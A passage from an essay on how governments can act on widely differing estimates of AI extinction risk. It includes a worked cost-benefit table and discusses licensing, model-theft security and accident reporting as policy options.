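One reply is that a minister who calls the risk "remote" has also made an estimate, in a form that is harder to challenge. Scott Alexander had similarly argued earlier that year that a probability can clearly state what someone believes even when it rests on little evidence. Another reply is that the argument from legitimacy also applies to a government that lets companies build a dangerous technology, because it too imposes a risk on people who could reasonably object. Nuclear regulators have long used experts' probabilities where they lacked data, but they could test their experts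 on related measurements, and there is no comparable test for estimates of AI extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no single figure is reliable enough to justify a very costly policy. But the figures are still useful, because some decisions would be the same across the whole range. Suppose a government would pay $10 billion to remove each 0.01 percentage points of extinction risk, and a safety measure would cut the risk by a tenth.

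| Risk before the measure | Value of the measure | Worth $5 billion? | Worth $500 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (B) | $12 billion | Yes | No |
| 2.5% (average of log-odds) | $250 billion | Yes | No |
| 11.5% (average of probabilities) | $1.15 trillion | Yes | Yes |
| 20% (A) | $2 trillion | Yes | Yes |

The government can adopt the $5 billion measure without deciding whom to believe. Whether it should adopt the $500 billion measure depends on the method of averaging, and a government should be reluctant to base such an expensive decision on a technical convention. It could instead fund research to narrow the range, and agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger the larger measure. But if A is right, each year of waiting leaves people exposed to a danger that was worth far more than $500 billion to reduce.

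The table also assumes that everyone agrees about what the measure would do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting advanced AI to a few licensed companies could make society more fragile by concentrating power and leaving fewer people able to build defences. Someone who expects AI systems to escape control might think the same policy essential. If a measure raises the risk on one view and lowers it on another, it is not a safe choice whatever the probability of catastrophe, so a government looking for common ground has to compare the forecasters' reasons as well as their numbers. Better security against the theft of AI models and compulsory reporting of serious accidents are more promising, because both worried and unworried people can expect them to help.
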